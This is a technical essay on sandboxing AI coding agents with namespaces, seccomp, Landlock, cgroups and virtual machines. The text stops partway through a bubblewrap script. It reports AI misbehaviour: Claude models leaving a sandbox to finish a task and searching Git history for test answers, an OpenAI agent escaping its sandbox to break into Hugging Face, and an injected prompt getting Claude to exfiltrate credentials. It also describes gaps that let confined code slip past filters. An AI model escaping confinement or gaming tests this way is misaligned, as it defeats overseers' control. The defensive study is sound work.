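# Hardware virtualisation and operating-system isolation for confining the tool calls of AI agents

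## What happens on a machine when an agent calls a tool

An AI agent is a language model that a program, called the *harness*, runs in a loop so that the model's output leads to actions on a computer. The model produces only text, some of which requests an action, such as running a command or fetching a web page. Such a request is called a *tool call*. The harness sends the model its context, receives the tool calls and starts whatever carries them out. Confining an agent means limiting what those actions can reach, on the machine and beyond it. Most sandboxes for agents do this with operating-system and processor features that existed long before language models.

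In the glossary for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. The term "harness" is new, and Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) present their account of it in *Externalization in LLM Agents* as a synthesis of current practice rather than a closed definition.

The running example is a coding agent that a developer has asked to fix a failing test in a repository. The agent has to run the test suite, read and edit source files, install some packages, look up a few rows in a database on the same machine, and push a branch with the fix to a Git server. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives nearly the same sequence for the request "fix the failing tests": run the suite, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit them, and run the suite again.

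In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded 144 runs of Claude Code on software engineering tasks, using two models. Shell commands took 80.6% of tool time with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 98.8% with GLM-4.7-Flash. Test runs made up 73.3% and 44.5% of that shell time respectively, and package installation about a tenth. Both models are small and their habits differ, so the exact shares matter less than the finding that tests and installs take up so much of the time. Those are the two steps in which the agent runs large amounts of code that neither the model nor the developer has just written.

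### From the model's text to a running process

The first step is to "run the tests". A model on its own can only propose a command, as OpenAI puts it in its account of shell tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows what the proposal looks like in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first sends the model a list of tool definitions, including one for a shell tool that takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. The model's answer then contains a structured item of type `function_call`, with the tool's name (`shell`), the arguments (in the example, `pytest` and the path of the repository) and an identifier for the call. At this point, the developer's machine has only received text.

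The harness parses the item and starts a *process*, which is a running program together with its memory, its open files and a record of the user account it runs under. A process can compute freely in its own memory, but it can reach the disk, the network or another process only through the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. It does this by making a *system call*, a request to the kernel, such as to open a file, send data or start another program. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that this interface is narrow in places, since on Unix-like systems almost every attempt to read stored data goes through the single call `read`, with memory mapping as the main exception.

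On Linux, starting a command classically takes two system calls. `fork` makes a copy of the calling process, and `execve` loads a different program into the copy. The copy keeps the user account, the working directory and, normally, the environment variables, which often hold access tokens. In the example the harness starts a shell, the shell starts `pytest` in the same way, and `pytest` may start worker processes, a compiler or `git`:

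```
harness
├── database MCP server
└── shell
    └── pytest
        ├── test worker
        └── git
```

This process tree is the only durable link between what the model wrote and what the machine did. *AgentSight* (2025), a monitoring system for agents, follows `fork` and `execve` events to trace the actions of child processes back through this tree to the agent. It also matches file names and commands in the model's text against the arguments of later system calls.

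When `pytest` finishes, the harness collects its output, attaches the call's identifier, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat many times. Zheng and colleagues found three or more consecutive runs of the same test command in 85% of the tasks they ran with Haiku and 97% of those with GLM, and the longest stretch was 56 runs. A boundary therefore has to hold for a long series of process trees, each of which can find files left by earlier ones.

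### Tool calls that never pass through the shell

The database query instead goes to an *MCP server*, a program that offers tools to an agent over the Model Context Protocol, on the same machine or remotely. Under the protocol's specification, the harness launches a local server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it, one per line, over the server's standard input and output. A remote server receives the request over HTTP. In the protocol's July 2026 revision, the HTTP headers include the method (`tools/call`) and the name of the tool (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026).

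When the agent looks up its rows, the MCP server opens a connection to the database, using the password in its configuration. The server has been running since the session began, so no new shell starts. The database is a third process, often running under its own account, and it applies its own permissions to the query. Limiting the shell therefore doesn't restrict the server's connection or change the database's permissions. Bolin states that Codex's sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own guardrails.

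Other tools run inside the harness. The University of Vermont notes in its guidance on Claude Code that the built-in sandbox governs shell commands and their child processes but not the built-in file-reading tool. How much this matters depends on the harness. *AgentLens* (2026) traced tool calls across several agent frameworks. It found that `grep`, `cat` and `find` accounted for 66% of calls in SWE-agent, while more than half of the calls in Agno and CAMEL went through the framework's own wrappers rather than direct shell commands.

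If the test suite starts a temporary database in Docker, the Docker client sends a request to the Docker daemon, a background service, which creates the new processes under a different parent. Pirch and colleagues had to extend their monitoring to cover this case. The daemon also commonly runs with administrator rights, which the developer's own account may lack.

Checking whether an agent is confined has to start with listing these routes, because a sandbox may contain `pytest` but not the database server.

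### Whose rights the tests have

When `pytest` opens a file, the kernel checks the process's user account against the file's owner and permissions. The process inherits that account through the process tree from the harness, which inherited it from the developer who typed the command. By default, the test suite can therefore do everything the developer can, including reading other repositories in the home directory, reading the SSH key that `git push` will need, and connecting to any address on the network. Anthropic describes this as a feature, since build tools, package managers and scripts all work for the agent as they do for the user.

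Any code that a command loads receives these rights, though the developer may think of them as lent to the model. `pytest` executes the test files in the repository and every package they import, and many packages run scripts when they are installed. The tool's name is therefore of little use in predicting what a call will do. Zheng and colleagues found that peak memory differed by a factor of 13.7 between calls to the same shell tool, depending on the command. They did not measure file access, but it can vary for the same reason, because the harness's single "shell" tool can run any program on the machine.

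Many people seem to leave this default in place. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 80 people, and of the 68 who used coding agents, fewer than 40% ran their agent in a sandbox. He recruited respondents through his professional network and university forums, and treats the result as an informal signal.

### Why a sentence in the prompt does not limit a process

If a developer's prompt tells an agent not to read anything outside the repository, that instruction makes some of the model's outputs less likely, but it does not limit which files programs on the machine can open. The instruction is part of the model's input and never reaches the kernel. Even if the model follows it perfectly and requests only `pytest`, an imported package can still open the developer's SSH key. The kernel allows this because the process runs under the developer's account, and no component on the machine checks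 the system call against the prompt.

Text that a model reads after its instructions, such as a web page or an error message, can mislead it. Pirch and colleagues observe that security guidance in an agent's instruction files takes effect only if the model follows it, so later context can override it. Their threat model treats the model as completely untrusted.

Rules in the harness offer stronger control. Claude Code, for example, checks each tool call against deny, ask and allow lists. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program enforces these rules whatever the prompt contains. For shell commands, however, the check works on the text of the command. The documentation warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around a program, because a rule that refuses commands beginning with `git push` does not match a push written in another form. A rule that allows `pytest` to start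 also does not control what `pytest` does once it is running.

Once a kernel rule applies to a process, the kernel checks every relevant system call from that process and its descendants, which inherit the rule as they inherit the user account. The check is the same however the command was worded and whatever its intention. A lecture at UT Austin separates two decisions that people often confuse. The operating system should enforce what the agent can touch, and the harness should decide when the agent must stop and ask a person. Approval prompts are useful for the second decision but are a poor substitute for the first, because the person approves only a line of text, not the tree of processes that the machine runs.

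Some experimental evidence supports the difference. Pirch and colleagues ran 16 attack scenarios, five of which tested sandboxing, against four general-purpose assistants of the OpenClaw type, which run on the user's own machine and accept third-party extensions. OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, failed all five sandboxing tests. Nanobot, with its optional Linux sandbox switched on, passed all five. IronClaw and NemoClaw each failed one, through what the researchers call minor mistakes. A partial repetition with other models gave broadly similar results, which suggests that the weakness lay in the architecture. The researchers excluded coding agents because those run in more tightly controlled environments, so the counts do not transfer to the running example. The results suggest that a boundary below the model can protect the machine, but only on the routes it covers.

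### Attack surface and trusted computing base

Security engineers describe a boundary with two lists. One is the *attack surface*, which is all the code and interfaces that confined code can reach and try to misuse. When `pytest` runs with no boundary, the attack surface includes the kernel's several hundred system calls, every file the developer's account can open, the database, the Docker daemon, the harness and its settings, and the network. Different measures remove different items from this list. For example, hiding the home directory removes the SSH key but not the system calls.

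The *trusted computing base* comprises the parts that must work correctly for the boundary to hold. Take the single requirement that the tests must not read the SSH key. If the only protection is a sentence in the prompt, the model belongs to the trusted computing base, and so does everything that can write into its context, as well as the test code itself. A harness rule adds the harness's command parser and still leaves the test code in. With a kernel rule, the model, `pytest` and the packages all drop out, and what remains is the kernel, the hardware, and the program that sets the rule. (The harness may well be that program, in which case it has to get the settings right before `pytest` starts.)

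The remaining trusted code is still large. A general-purpose kernel has millions of lines of code, mostly in languages that permit memory errors, and one exploitable bug in a reachable part can defeat the rule. Operating-system researchers have long tried to make the trusted part smaller. Nanobot does this for the harness, with a core loop of under 6,000 lines. Pirch and colleagues caution that, in any such design, moving code out of the core helps only if the moved code ends up with fewer rights and the core controls how the two interact.

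### Where a boundary can lie

A *container* is a group of processes to which the kernel gives a restricted view of the system, such as their own file tree. It has no kernel of its own, so `pytest` in a container makes its system calls to the same kernel as everything else on the machine. A *hypervisor* is software that uses processor support to run several operating systems separately on one machine. Each operating system is a *guest* with its own kernel, and the machine that isolates them is the *host*. A host program, the *virtual machine monitor* (VMM), sets up each virtual machine and emulates its devices.

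With these terms, the places for a boundary are easy to state:

- Rules in the shared kernel: the tool makes its system calls to the host's kernel, which refuses whatever the rules exclude.
- A second kernel in user space: an ordinary program on the host answers the tool's system calls and makes only a smaller set of its own to the host's kernel.
- A separate kernel behind hardware virtualisation: the tool runs in a guest and makes its system calls to the guest's kernel, while the processor keeps the guest's memory apart from the host's.

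Prasakis classifies agent sandboxes similarly but has no class for the user-space kernel. He argues for small virtual machines because the untrusted agent runs on a stripped-down guest kernel, cannot reach the host's kernel, and would have to break out through the VMM. "Cannot reach" is slightly too strong, since the VMM is a process on the host and makes system calls there on the guest's behalf. The real advantage is that this path is much narrower than the one a container leaves open.

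Language runtimes are a fourth place to restrict code. Programs compiled for WebAssembly, a portable instruction format, or for the Java virtual machine run inside another program that can limit which functions they call. IronClaw runs tools in WebAssembly when it calls them directly, and gives them access to the workspace and a list of permitted addresses. It does not do this when the call goes through an MCP server. WebAssembly and the Java virtual machine cover only part of the coding agent's work, because `git`, the compiler and many packages are native programs that these runtimes cannot execute unless someone rebuilds them.

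## Deciding what the boundary must hold and where it runs

Before choosing a mechanism, a developer has to write down what the boundary protects, what it protects against, and which programs run inside it. This takes some thought for the coding agent with the failing test, because its database query and its push have to cross any boundary the developer draws.

### Where the harm can come from

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post about the company's own agents, sorts risks by source. A user may misuse the agent, either maliciously or by ordering a destructive command without understanding it. The model may do something harmful that nobody asked for. An outside attacker may reach the agent through a file, a tool or the network, for example by *prompt injection*, which means planting text that the model follows as if it were an instruction.

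The second source remains even as models improve. Anthropic reports that Claude models have left a sandbox to finish a task, and have searched a repository's Git history for the answers to a coding test. In the company's experience, more capable models make fewer plain mistakes but are better at finding routes nobody thought to forbid.

SideKernel, the small virtual machine that Prasakis built for coding agents on Macs, has a simpler threat model, which treats the agent as an adversary with full privileges inside the sandbox, whatever made it hostile. That suits a kernel rule, which applies regardless of intent, but the source of harm still matters when deciding who may change the boundary. If users can cause harm, even unwittingly, a setting they can switch off mid-task is a weak point. For users who cannot judge a shell command, Anthropic recommends an always-on boundary that administrators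 set.

A threat model also needs a list of exclusions. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a process sandbox for Linux workstations that trusts the host's kernel, the sandbox's own supervisor and the agent program that embeds it. Its threat model excludes kernel vulnerabilities, side channels (leaks through timing or shared hardware), local attackers who already have privileges, and deliberate exhaustion of the kernel's resources. These exclusions are reasonable on a laptop where the main worries are a stray deletion and a package script that steals a key, but they would be a poor choice for a company that runs strangers' code on shared servers. Anthropic does this for its chat service, claude.ai, so the boundary there has to protect the company's machines and keep customers apart.

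### Towards the host and towards the network

Prasakis draws two boundaries around a sandbox. The south boundary lies between the sandbox and the machine it runs on, and protects that machine from malware, deletions and unwanted edits. The north boundary lies between the sandbox and every other machine. A hostile package can come in across it, private source code can go out, and the agent can attack somebody else's systems.

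In the running example, package installation and the push cross the north boundary. The database query crosses the south boundary because the database is on the same machine, even though the client reaches it over a network connection. If the sandbox shares the host's network, a rule that blocks the internet but allows local connections still exposes every service listening for them.

SideKernel deliberately makes any port that opens inside the sandbox available on the host. Prasakis accepts the risk that a malicious agent could offer harmful services this way, for the sake of convenience. He also accepts that the agent may read, edit or destroy anything in the folder where the user started it. Some version of this second risk is unavoidable, since an agent needs write access to repair code and could use the same access to damage it.

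The two boundaries depend on each other. If the SSH key never enters the sandbox, no network rule has to keep it in. The source code does have to enter, so only the north boundary can stop it from leaving. That boundary has failed in practice. Prasakis cites the incident in which an OpenAI agent system escaped its sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The programs that filter traffic therefore belong to the trusted computing base and deserve as much scrutiny as the hypervisor.

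### How much approval prompts catch

Most of the evidence against counting approval prompts as a boundary comes from Anthropic. The company reports that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the share as 97%. Anthropic then added an operating-system sandbox that limits writes to the workspace and denies network access by default, and it reports that prompts fell by 84%.

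Neither figure measures safety. Users would approve nearly everything if nearly every command were harmless, and the 84% counts interruptions avoided, not harm prevented. A controlled study gives better evidence because its designers knew which command users should refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor give coding work to 1,053 paid testers and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

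The testers weren't working on their own code, so they risked less than developers who are. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing prompts with an automatic classifier. But low stakes alone don't easily explain why refusals became rarer as sessions went on.

Approval also fails when an attacker has deceived the person who gives it. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee to start Claude Code with a harmful prompt that looked like routine work. Across 25 runs of that prompt, Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address 24 times. Results from one prompt are weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed in general, but they show the limit of any defence that looks for departures from the user's wishes, because the user had submitted the request. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped the attack,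 by keeping the credentials file out of reach and blocking the outgoing request.

Six national cyber security agencies want people to keep control points throughout an agent's work. Their joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), recommends live monitoring, mandatory approval for decision-making steps, and ways to interrupt a running task and reverse actions. According to the trade publication TechInformed, the agencies want approval for actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, such as resetting systems, opening outgoing network connections and deleting critical records.

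They have a point, because a boundary cannot separate good permitted actions from bad ones. If the developer allows pushes to the Git server, the agent can push a branch that disables the login check as easily as a sound fix. Anthropic's data also suggest that people pay more attention when they are asked about larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

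Asking the user about every outgoing connection would again produce too many prompts, since one package installation can open dozens of connections. A developer can instead approve a list of destinations before the task starts, then review the push closely. Approval prompts have to appear outside the sandbox, where confined code cannot answer them. In SideKernel, a program inside the sandbox can request another file from the host or ask to reopen the network, but neither request takes effect until the user approves it on the host.

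### Harness inside, or only the code it runs

The simplest arrangement puts everything in one environment. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, the documentation for a feature of its agent toolkit, calls this convenient for prototypes. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the company's hosted service for long-running agents started this way, with the harness, the session log and the code that Claude wrote sharing one container. File edits were direct system calls, and the engineers had no interfaces between services to design.

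In practice, when a container failed, the session was lost. To debug a stuck session, an engineer would have had to open a shell in a container that often held the user's data. Credentials were also in the same container as untrusted code, so an injected instruction only had to get Claude to read its own environment to expose them.

Anthropic then moved the harness out of the container. The harness now calls the container like any other tool, sending a name and an input and getting text back. If the container dies, the harness passes an error to the model and can start a new one. Sessions that need no container no longer wait for one. Anthropic reports that the median time to the model's first output fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th percentile by over 90%.

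Keeping the harness outside the boundary also puts approvals, audit logs and recovery state out of reach of any code that `pytest` loads. OpenAI gives this as a reason for the split, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners ask operators to isolate agents in environments where the agents cannot write to logs. The network rules are simpler too, because a harness inside the boundary needs an exception to contact the model's provider. SideKernel runs Claude Code inside its virtual machine, for example, so its network switch leaves Anthropic's address open when it blocks everything else.

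The drawback is that the harness becomes part of the trusted computing base. It reads output that hostile programs may have written, as well as files from the repository. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a folder. Defenders should treat a repository's settings as untrusted input from the moment the harness starts.

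A harness outside the sandbox may also be able to exempt commands from it. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can lead it to run a command unsandboxed. A developer who keeps the harness outside should therefore remove this ability, or at least keep it from anything the model can influence.

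Each local MCP server can likewise run inside or outside the boundary. If the database's MCP server runs inside, it has the same limits as the shell, but the tests may be able to reach its password, and the boundary must allow a connection to the database. If it runs outside, the tests can't reach the password, but the database's own permissions become the main limit on a query. Placement also determines which network rules apply. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* explains that some MCP connections start in the developer's environment, which must allow them, while remote ones start from OpenAI's service, where the sandbox's rules have no effect.

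### What Claude Cowork gained and gave up

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, has gone through several of these arrangements. Its first version ran everything, including the agent loop, in a full virtual machine on the user's computer. The guest could access only the host files in the folder that the user had selected and in Claude's settings folder. Credentials stayed in the host's keychain. Unlike in Claude Code, no outside process could allow a command to run unconfined. Two of the virtual machine's six main protections worked from outside the guest's kernel, so they would have held even if the agent had gained administrator rights in the guest.

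When the agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, Cowork was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start, and the agent that might have explained the fault was unavailable too. To make Cowork more reliable, Anthropic moved the loop to the host and left code execution in the virtual machine. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* says that when the virtual machine is down, file and web tools keep working, while shell commands return an error instead of running on the host.

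Anthropic says that this move had minimal security impact, because the virtual machine still limits the files and network that the agent's code can reach. That holds for shell commands, but other tools moved as well. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, file reads and writes in connected folders and web fetches in local sessions now run directly on the device, where the application's own permission checks restrict them. For those tools, the company replaced a hypervisor with its own code. In its engineering post, Anthropic names home-made components as the part most likely to fail, so "minimal" seems to understate the impact somewhat.

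Anthropic next moved the local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. Inside it, they were harder to audit, and their dependencies broke when the virtual machine updated. Servers that had to talk to local processes, such as databases, could not work there at all. The database server in the running example is of this kind. Moving the servers out meant no longer containing them, so Anthropic treats them like any other software that a user installs and lets administrators decide which ones to allow.

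By October 2026, Cowork sessions ran in the cloud by default, though existing desktop installations could keep running them locally. Anthropic now runs the loop and the code together again, in a sandbox on its own servers that lasts for one session. Outgoing traffic passes through a proxy that the sandbox cannot reconfigure. Tokens for connected services never enter the sandbox, and the tokens it does hold expire within hours. The sandbox can reach the user's computer only through the desktop application, and it can access files there only in folders the user has connected.

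Running the agent in the cloud protects the user's machine much better, but Anthropic's servers now process every local file the agent opens, and local MCP servers do not run in cloud sessions. A company's security software cannot monitor the cloud sandbox, just as it could not monitor the local virtual machine.

Anthropic took the harness out of the container in one product and put it back beside the code in another. Both designs keep the credentials for connected services outside the boundary and make the authorised calls from there. For a developer with a single agent, the more useful rule is probably that the harness can go wherever it runs most reliably, as long as the code it starts cannot reach long-lived credentials or change the traffic filter.

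### A specification for the coding agent

A written specification turns these decisions into settings that somebody can check. Wang and Zheng divide a policy into files, network endpoints, resource limits and events to watch at run time. They also point out that installing packages and running tests need different rights, and that a supervisor can see the change when the test runner starts. The specification below uses that division. Package scripts run while the registry is reachable, so they see the dependency list but not the source code. The tests see the source code but have no outside connection. (Some projects must build themselves during installation, and there the developer has to accept that install scripts can read the source.)

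The harness stays outside the boundary to protect the approvals and the log. The file tools go inside with the shell so that the same boundary confines both. The database server has to stay on the host, so a read-only database account limits the agent's access to it.

| Item | Setting for the running example |
|---|---|
| Assets | The SSH key, other repositories and the rest of the home directory; the private source code; other people's systems |
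| Threats | User misuse, model misbehaviour and outside attackers. All code inside counts as hostile. Side channels are out of scope; kernel bugs are in scope if the agent may install unvetted packages |
| Inside | The shell and every process it starts; the tools that read and edit files |
| Outside | The harness, approval dialog and log; the database MCP server; a credential broker, which adds keys to approved outgoing requests |
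| Readable paths | Installation: dependency list and system libraries. Tests: repository, installed packages and system libraries. Nothing else in the home directory |
| Writable paths | Installation: package directory and a temporary directory. Tests: the working copy and a temporary directory, but not the harness's settings or Git's hooks and configuration |
| Destinations | Installation: the package registry, for downloads only. Tests: none. Push: this repository on the Git server, through the broker |
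| Credentials | None inside. The broker holds a token for this one repository; the MCP server holds a password for a read-only database account |
| Limits | 4 processor cores, 8 GB of memory, 500 processes, 20 GB of disk, 15 minutes per command |
| Lifetime | A new environment for each task, which the harness deletes after the push or after four hours. Tokens expire at the same time; the log remains |
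| Human approval | The list of destinations before the start, the push, and any exception to this table |

The limits are starting values, and measuring one run of the repository's own test suite will give better ones. The sections on files and network access explain how the files enter the sandbox and how the broker works.

Even if every setting in the table works, the agent can still read a row from the database, write it into a source file and send it out with the push. Wang and Zheng write more generally that an agent is dangerous when it combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate outside, and that confining one process cannot separate them because a legitimate step often needs all three. Here the check is the developer's approval of the push, which works only if the developer reads the changes first.

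## Confining a tool with the host kernel's own controls

Linux can enforce nearly all of the coding agent's specification without a virtual machine, but this takes several facilities, because each removes a different kind of access. They have an advantage over checks inside an agent program because the kernel enforces them from outside the process they restrict. In all four assistants that Pirch and colleagues tested, the code that controlled file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed input, so an attacker who took over one had also taken over the other.

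### Namespaces

A *namespace* gives a group of processes its own version of something the whole machine normally shares. Linux has eight kinds. A launcher creates them with the system call `unshare`, or by passing flags to `clone` when it starts a child process.

In a new mount namespace, the launcher can build a file tree from only the directories the tests need. The tests cannot open the SSH key because no path leads to it. In a new PID namespace, the tests can see only each other, so they cannot send a signal to the harness or inspect its memory. A new network namespace has only a loopback interface, which a machine uses to talk to itself, and this interface is separate from the host's. The tests therefore cannot reach the internet or a database that listens on the host's local address.

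A *UNIX socket* is a connection point for processes on the same machine. Some of these sockets have a name in the file tree, and a network namespace does not affect them. The Docker daemon usually listens on a named socket, so if that socket appears in the sandbox's file tree and the account has permission to use it, the tests can use the daemon to start an unconfined process. The developer therefore has to plan the mount and network namespaces together.

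Creating most namespaces normally requires administrator rights. User namespaces remove that requirement because an ordinary process has administrator powers inside a new one, but only over resources that belong to the namespace. Sandboxes that need no root access depend on this. User namespaces also let every program on the machine call kernel code that previously only root could call, and researchers have found many flaws in that code, so Ubuntu restricts the feature. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that, from Ubuntu 24.04, the default policy stops the sandbox launcher bubblewrap from creating user namespaces. Its remedy is an exception for bubblewrap alone, which is much better than lifting the restriction for every program.

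### Capabilities and no_new_privs

Linux divides the administrator's power into about forty *capabilities*. For example, `CAP_NET_ADMIN` lets a process configure network interfaces, and `CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE` lets it ignore file permissions. `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` covers so many operations, including mounting file systems, that it comes close to full control. A launcher drops capabilities before it starts the tool, and can also prevent later programs from regaining them.

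Dropping capabilities matters for a process that runs as root in a container or a user namespace, but a developer's ordinary processes have none to drop. Dropping capabilities does not protect the SSH key, because the key belongs to the developer's account and reading it requires no capabilities.

The `no_new_privs` flag stops a process from gaining privileges by starting another program. A process sets it on itself with `prctl`, every descendant inherits it, and nobody can clear it. If the tests then run `sudo`, it starts but stays under the developer's account and fails. The flag does not affect services that already run with more privileges, so the Docker daemon remains a problem. An unprivileged process must set the flag before it can install either of the next two controls, since otherwise a program with raised privileges could run under rules that its author never expected.

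### System call filters

A *seccomp filter* is a small program that the kernel runs at the start of every system call. Its input includes the call's number and up to six argument values. Its return value determines what the kernel does next, for example allow the call, make it fail with an error, or kill the process. Child processes inherit the filter. A process can add filters but never remove them, and if several apply, the kernel takes the strictest action they return.

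A filter can block access to parts of the kernel that a test suite never needs, such as module loading, and so reduce the kernel's attack surface.

Filters can't enforce rules about paths. When a program opens a file, it passes the kernel a *pointer*, the address in its memory where the path is stored. The filter receives this address but can't read the path, so it can block all file opening but can't restrict it to the repository. The newer call for creating processes, `clone3`, has the same problem because its options are also stored in memory. Filters often report `clone3` as unavailable so that programs fall back to the older `clone`, whose flags are passed as a plain value. Another gap is `io_uring`, which lets a program queue file and network operations without making a separate system call for each. A filter that blocks `connect` misses connections made this way, so the cautious choice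 is to block `io_uring` setup altogether.

*Seccomp user notification* lets a filter also refer a system call to a second process, the *supervisor*. The kernel suspends the call and notifies the supervisor, which can examine the call and decide how to handle it. Wang and Zheng note that Docker and runc (the program that starts Docker's containers) can already forward selected calls this way. Unlike a filter, the supervisor can read the data a pointer refers to, but doing so creates a risk, covered below.

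### Landlock

Landlock fills the gap that filters leave for files. A process creates a ruleset that names the kinds of access to control, adds rules that allow some of them beneath particular directories, and then applies the ruleset to itself. From then on, the kernel refuses every controlled access that no rule allows, for that process and its descendants. None of this needs administrator rights. Each version of the interface has extended what a ruleset can control:

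| Interface version | Linux version | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13 | Reading, writing, executing, creating and removing files |
| 2 | 5.19 | Moving or linking files between directories, which version 1 always refused |
| 3 | 6.2 | Shortening existing files |
| 4 | 6.7 | Listening on and connecting to TCP ports |
| 5 | 6.10 | Device-specific commands |
| 6 | 6.12 | Signals and abstract UNIX sockets (those without a path) that cross the sandbox's edge |
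| 7 | 6.15 | Control over the logging of refusals, but no new restriction |
| Later | After 6.19 | Connecting to named UNIX sockets |

The last row covers a 2026 change to the Linux kernel that lets a Landlock ruleset control connections to named sockets, with rules that allow them by path. With this change, a ruleset can stop the tests from connecting to the Docker daemon, which Landlock alone cannot do on Linux 6.19 or older.

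Landlock's network rules cover TCP port numbers but not addresses, so a rule that allows port 443, which nearly all secure websites use, allows it for every server. Wang and Zheng also point out that Landlock does not cover UDP, the protocol that carries most name lookups. It does not cover some operations on file metadata either, such as reading a file's size or changing its permissions.

Because the versions differ, a launcher needs a way to handle old kernels. The Linux kernel documentation recommends a best-effort approach, in which a program applies whichever restrictions the running kernel supports. This suits a program that restricts itself as an extra precaution, but it is a poor default for an agent, because the developer may rely on restrictions that were never applied. Sandlock, Wang and Zheng's process sandbox, will not start on any version older than 6.

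### SELinux and AppArmor

SELinux and AppArmor provide *mandatory access control*, in which an administrator loads the rules and ordinary users cannot relax them. SELinux gives every process and file a label and permits only the listed combinations. AppArmor attaches a profile to a program, listing the paths and capabilities the program may use. On a server that runs many containers, SELinux can give each one a separate label, so a process in one container cannot open another's files even if a wrongly mounted directory exposes them.

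On developer machines, distributions usually leave the user's shell and the programs it starts unconfined, so `pytest` runs without any such rule until an administrator writes one. An agent that any developer can install therefore can't rely on either system. A company that manages its machines can still use them, for example to protect its credential files from every agent at once.

### Limits on memory, processor time and process count

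*Control groups*, or cgroups, stop a test from using all the machine's memory, which none of the controls so far does. In version 2, each group is a directory in a special file system. A launcher writes limits into files in that directory and adds a process to the group. The kernel then counts the resources used by that process and all its descendants together.

In the running example, `pids.max` would be 500, and the kernel refuses to create another process or thread when the tests try to exceed it. `cpu.max` limits processor time to the equivalent of four cores, and the kernel slows the group down when it reaches that limit. If the group reaches the 8 GB set in `memory.max`, the kernel tries to reclaim memory and kills a process in the group if that fails. Cgroups can limit the speed of disk access but not the amount of disk space, so the 20 GB limit in the specification needs a file-system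 quota or a volume of fixed size.

### What a container consists of

Linux has no kernel object called a container. A runtime such as runc creates namespaces, sets up an image as the file tree, puts the process into a cgroup, drops capabilities, and loads a seccomp filter and usually an SELinux or AppArmor profile before starting the program. If the configuration omits one of these parts, the result still looks and behaves like a container.

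Docker does not create a user namespace by default, so root inside the container is also root to the host's kernel, and only the container's other restrictions limit what it can do. The `--privileged` option removes most of them. Rootless Docker avoids running as host root, but according to Wang and Zheng it needs user namespaces and some user ID configuration on the host. To judge whether an agent that "runs in a container" is confined, a reviewer therefore needs the list of the container's mounts, capabilities and filters.

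### When memory changes after the check

Suppose a supervisor is meant to let the install step connect only to the package registry. The install script calls `connect` and passes a pointer to the destination address. The kernel suspends the call, and the supervisor reads the address from the script's memory, confirms that it is the registry's, and tells the kernel to continue. The kernel then reads the address from the same memory to make the connection. Between the two reads, another thread of the script, which shares that memory, can change the address, and the kernel will then connect to a destination the supervisor did not approve.

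Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* race. Tal Garfinkel catalogued such races in sandboxes based on system calls in 2003. More careful inspection does not help, because the data can change after the supervisor inspects it and before the kernel uses it.

Sandlock's main defence is to keep most decisions away from the supervisor. If a decision can be made before the program starts, such as which directories are readable or which system calls are forbidden, Sandlock turns it into a Landlock rule or a seccomp filter. With Landlock, the kernel checks the file it has found, so changing the text of the path does not affect the check. Only decisions that depend on run-time information, such as the destination of a connection, go to the supervisor.

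For those connections, the supervisor copies the address once and checks the copy. It then duplicates the script's network socket with the `pidfd_getfd` call and makes the connection itself, using the checked copy. The script's original call never continues, so the kernel never reads the address from the script's memory. The supervisor also confirms before and after each read that the suspended call still exists, in case the process has exited and another has taken its process ID.

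Starting a program needs a different method because no other process can call `execve` on the script's behalf. If the developer wants to inspect the command's arguments, Sandlock reads them only after freezing every thread and process that could change them in memory. To find all of these threads and processes, it has to track each new child from its creation. If the system's settings forbid this tracking, Sandlock blocks the call.

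Wang and Zheng use the inspected arguments as a signal but don't rely on them to confine the tool. For instance, a callback can withdraw network access for the rest of the run when the test runner starts.

Sandlock can also connect separately confined stages with a pipe. One stage might read private data without any network access, while the next has network access but cannot open the data. This does not restrict what the first stage writes into the pipe, and the developer still has to find a workable way to divide the task.

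The design adds about 7,000 lines of Rust to the trusted computing base, and some of its limits are weaker. Sandlock does not use cgroups, so its supervisor counts the memory that processes request through particular system calls. Wang and Zheng consider this sufficient for buggy code but recommend cgroups against code that deliberately tries to exhaust the kernel. They ran ten checks of allowed and forbidden actions, and Sandlock enforced the policy in all of them. The checks covered predictable cases, such as reading a forbidden file, so they confirm that the rules take effect but hardly test the defence against races. `pytest`, `make` and `node` all worked unmodified once they had access to their temporary directories, which is more encouraging for the running example.

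### The test command in bubblewrap

Bubblewrap, run as `bwrap`, is a small launcher that combines several of these facilities without root access. Claude Code uses it on Linux. The script below confines the tests of the running example. `$REPO` is the repository, `$PACKAGES` is the directory of installed packages, and `$FILTER` is a compiled seccomp filter. The script must be stored outside the repository, or the agent could edit its own restrictions.

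```
#!/bin/sh
# run-tests.sh
exec bwrap \
  --unshare-user --unshare-all --disable-userns \
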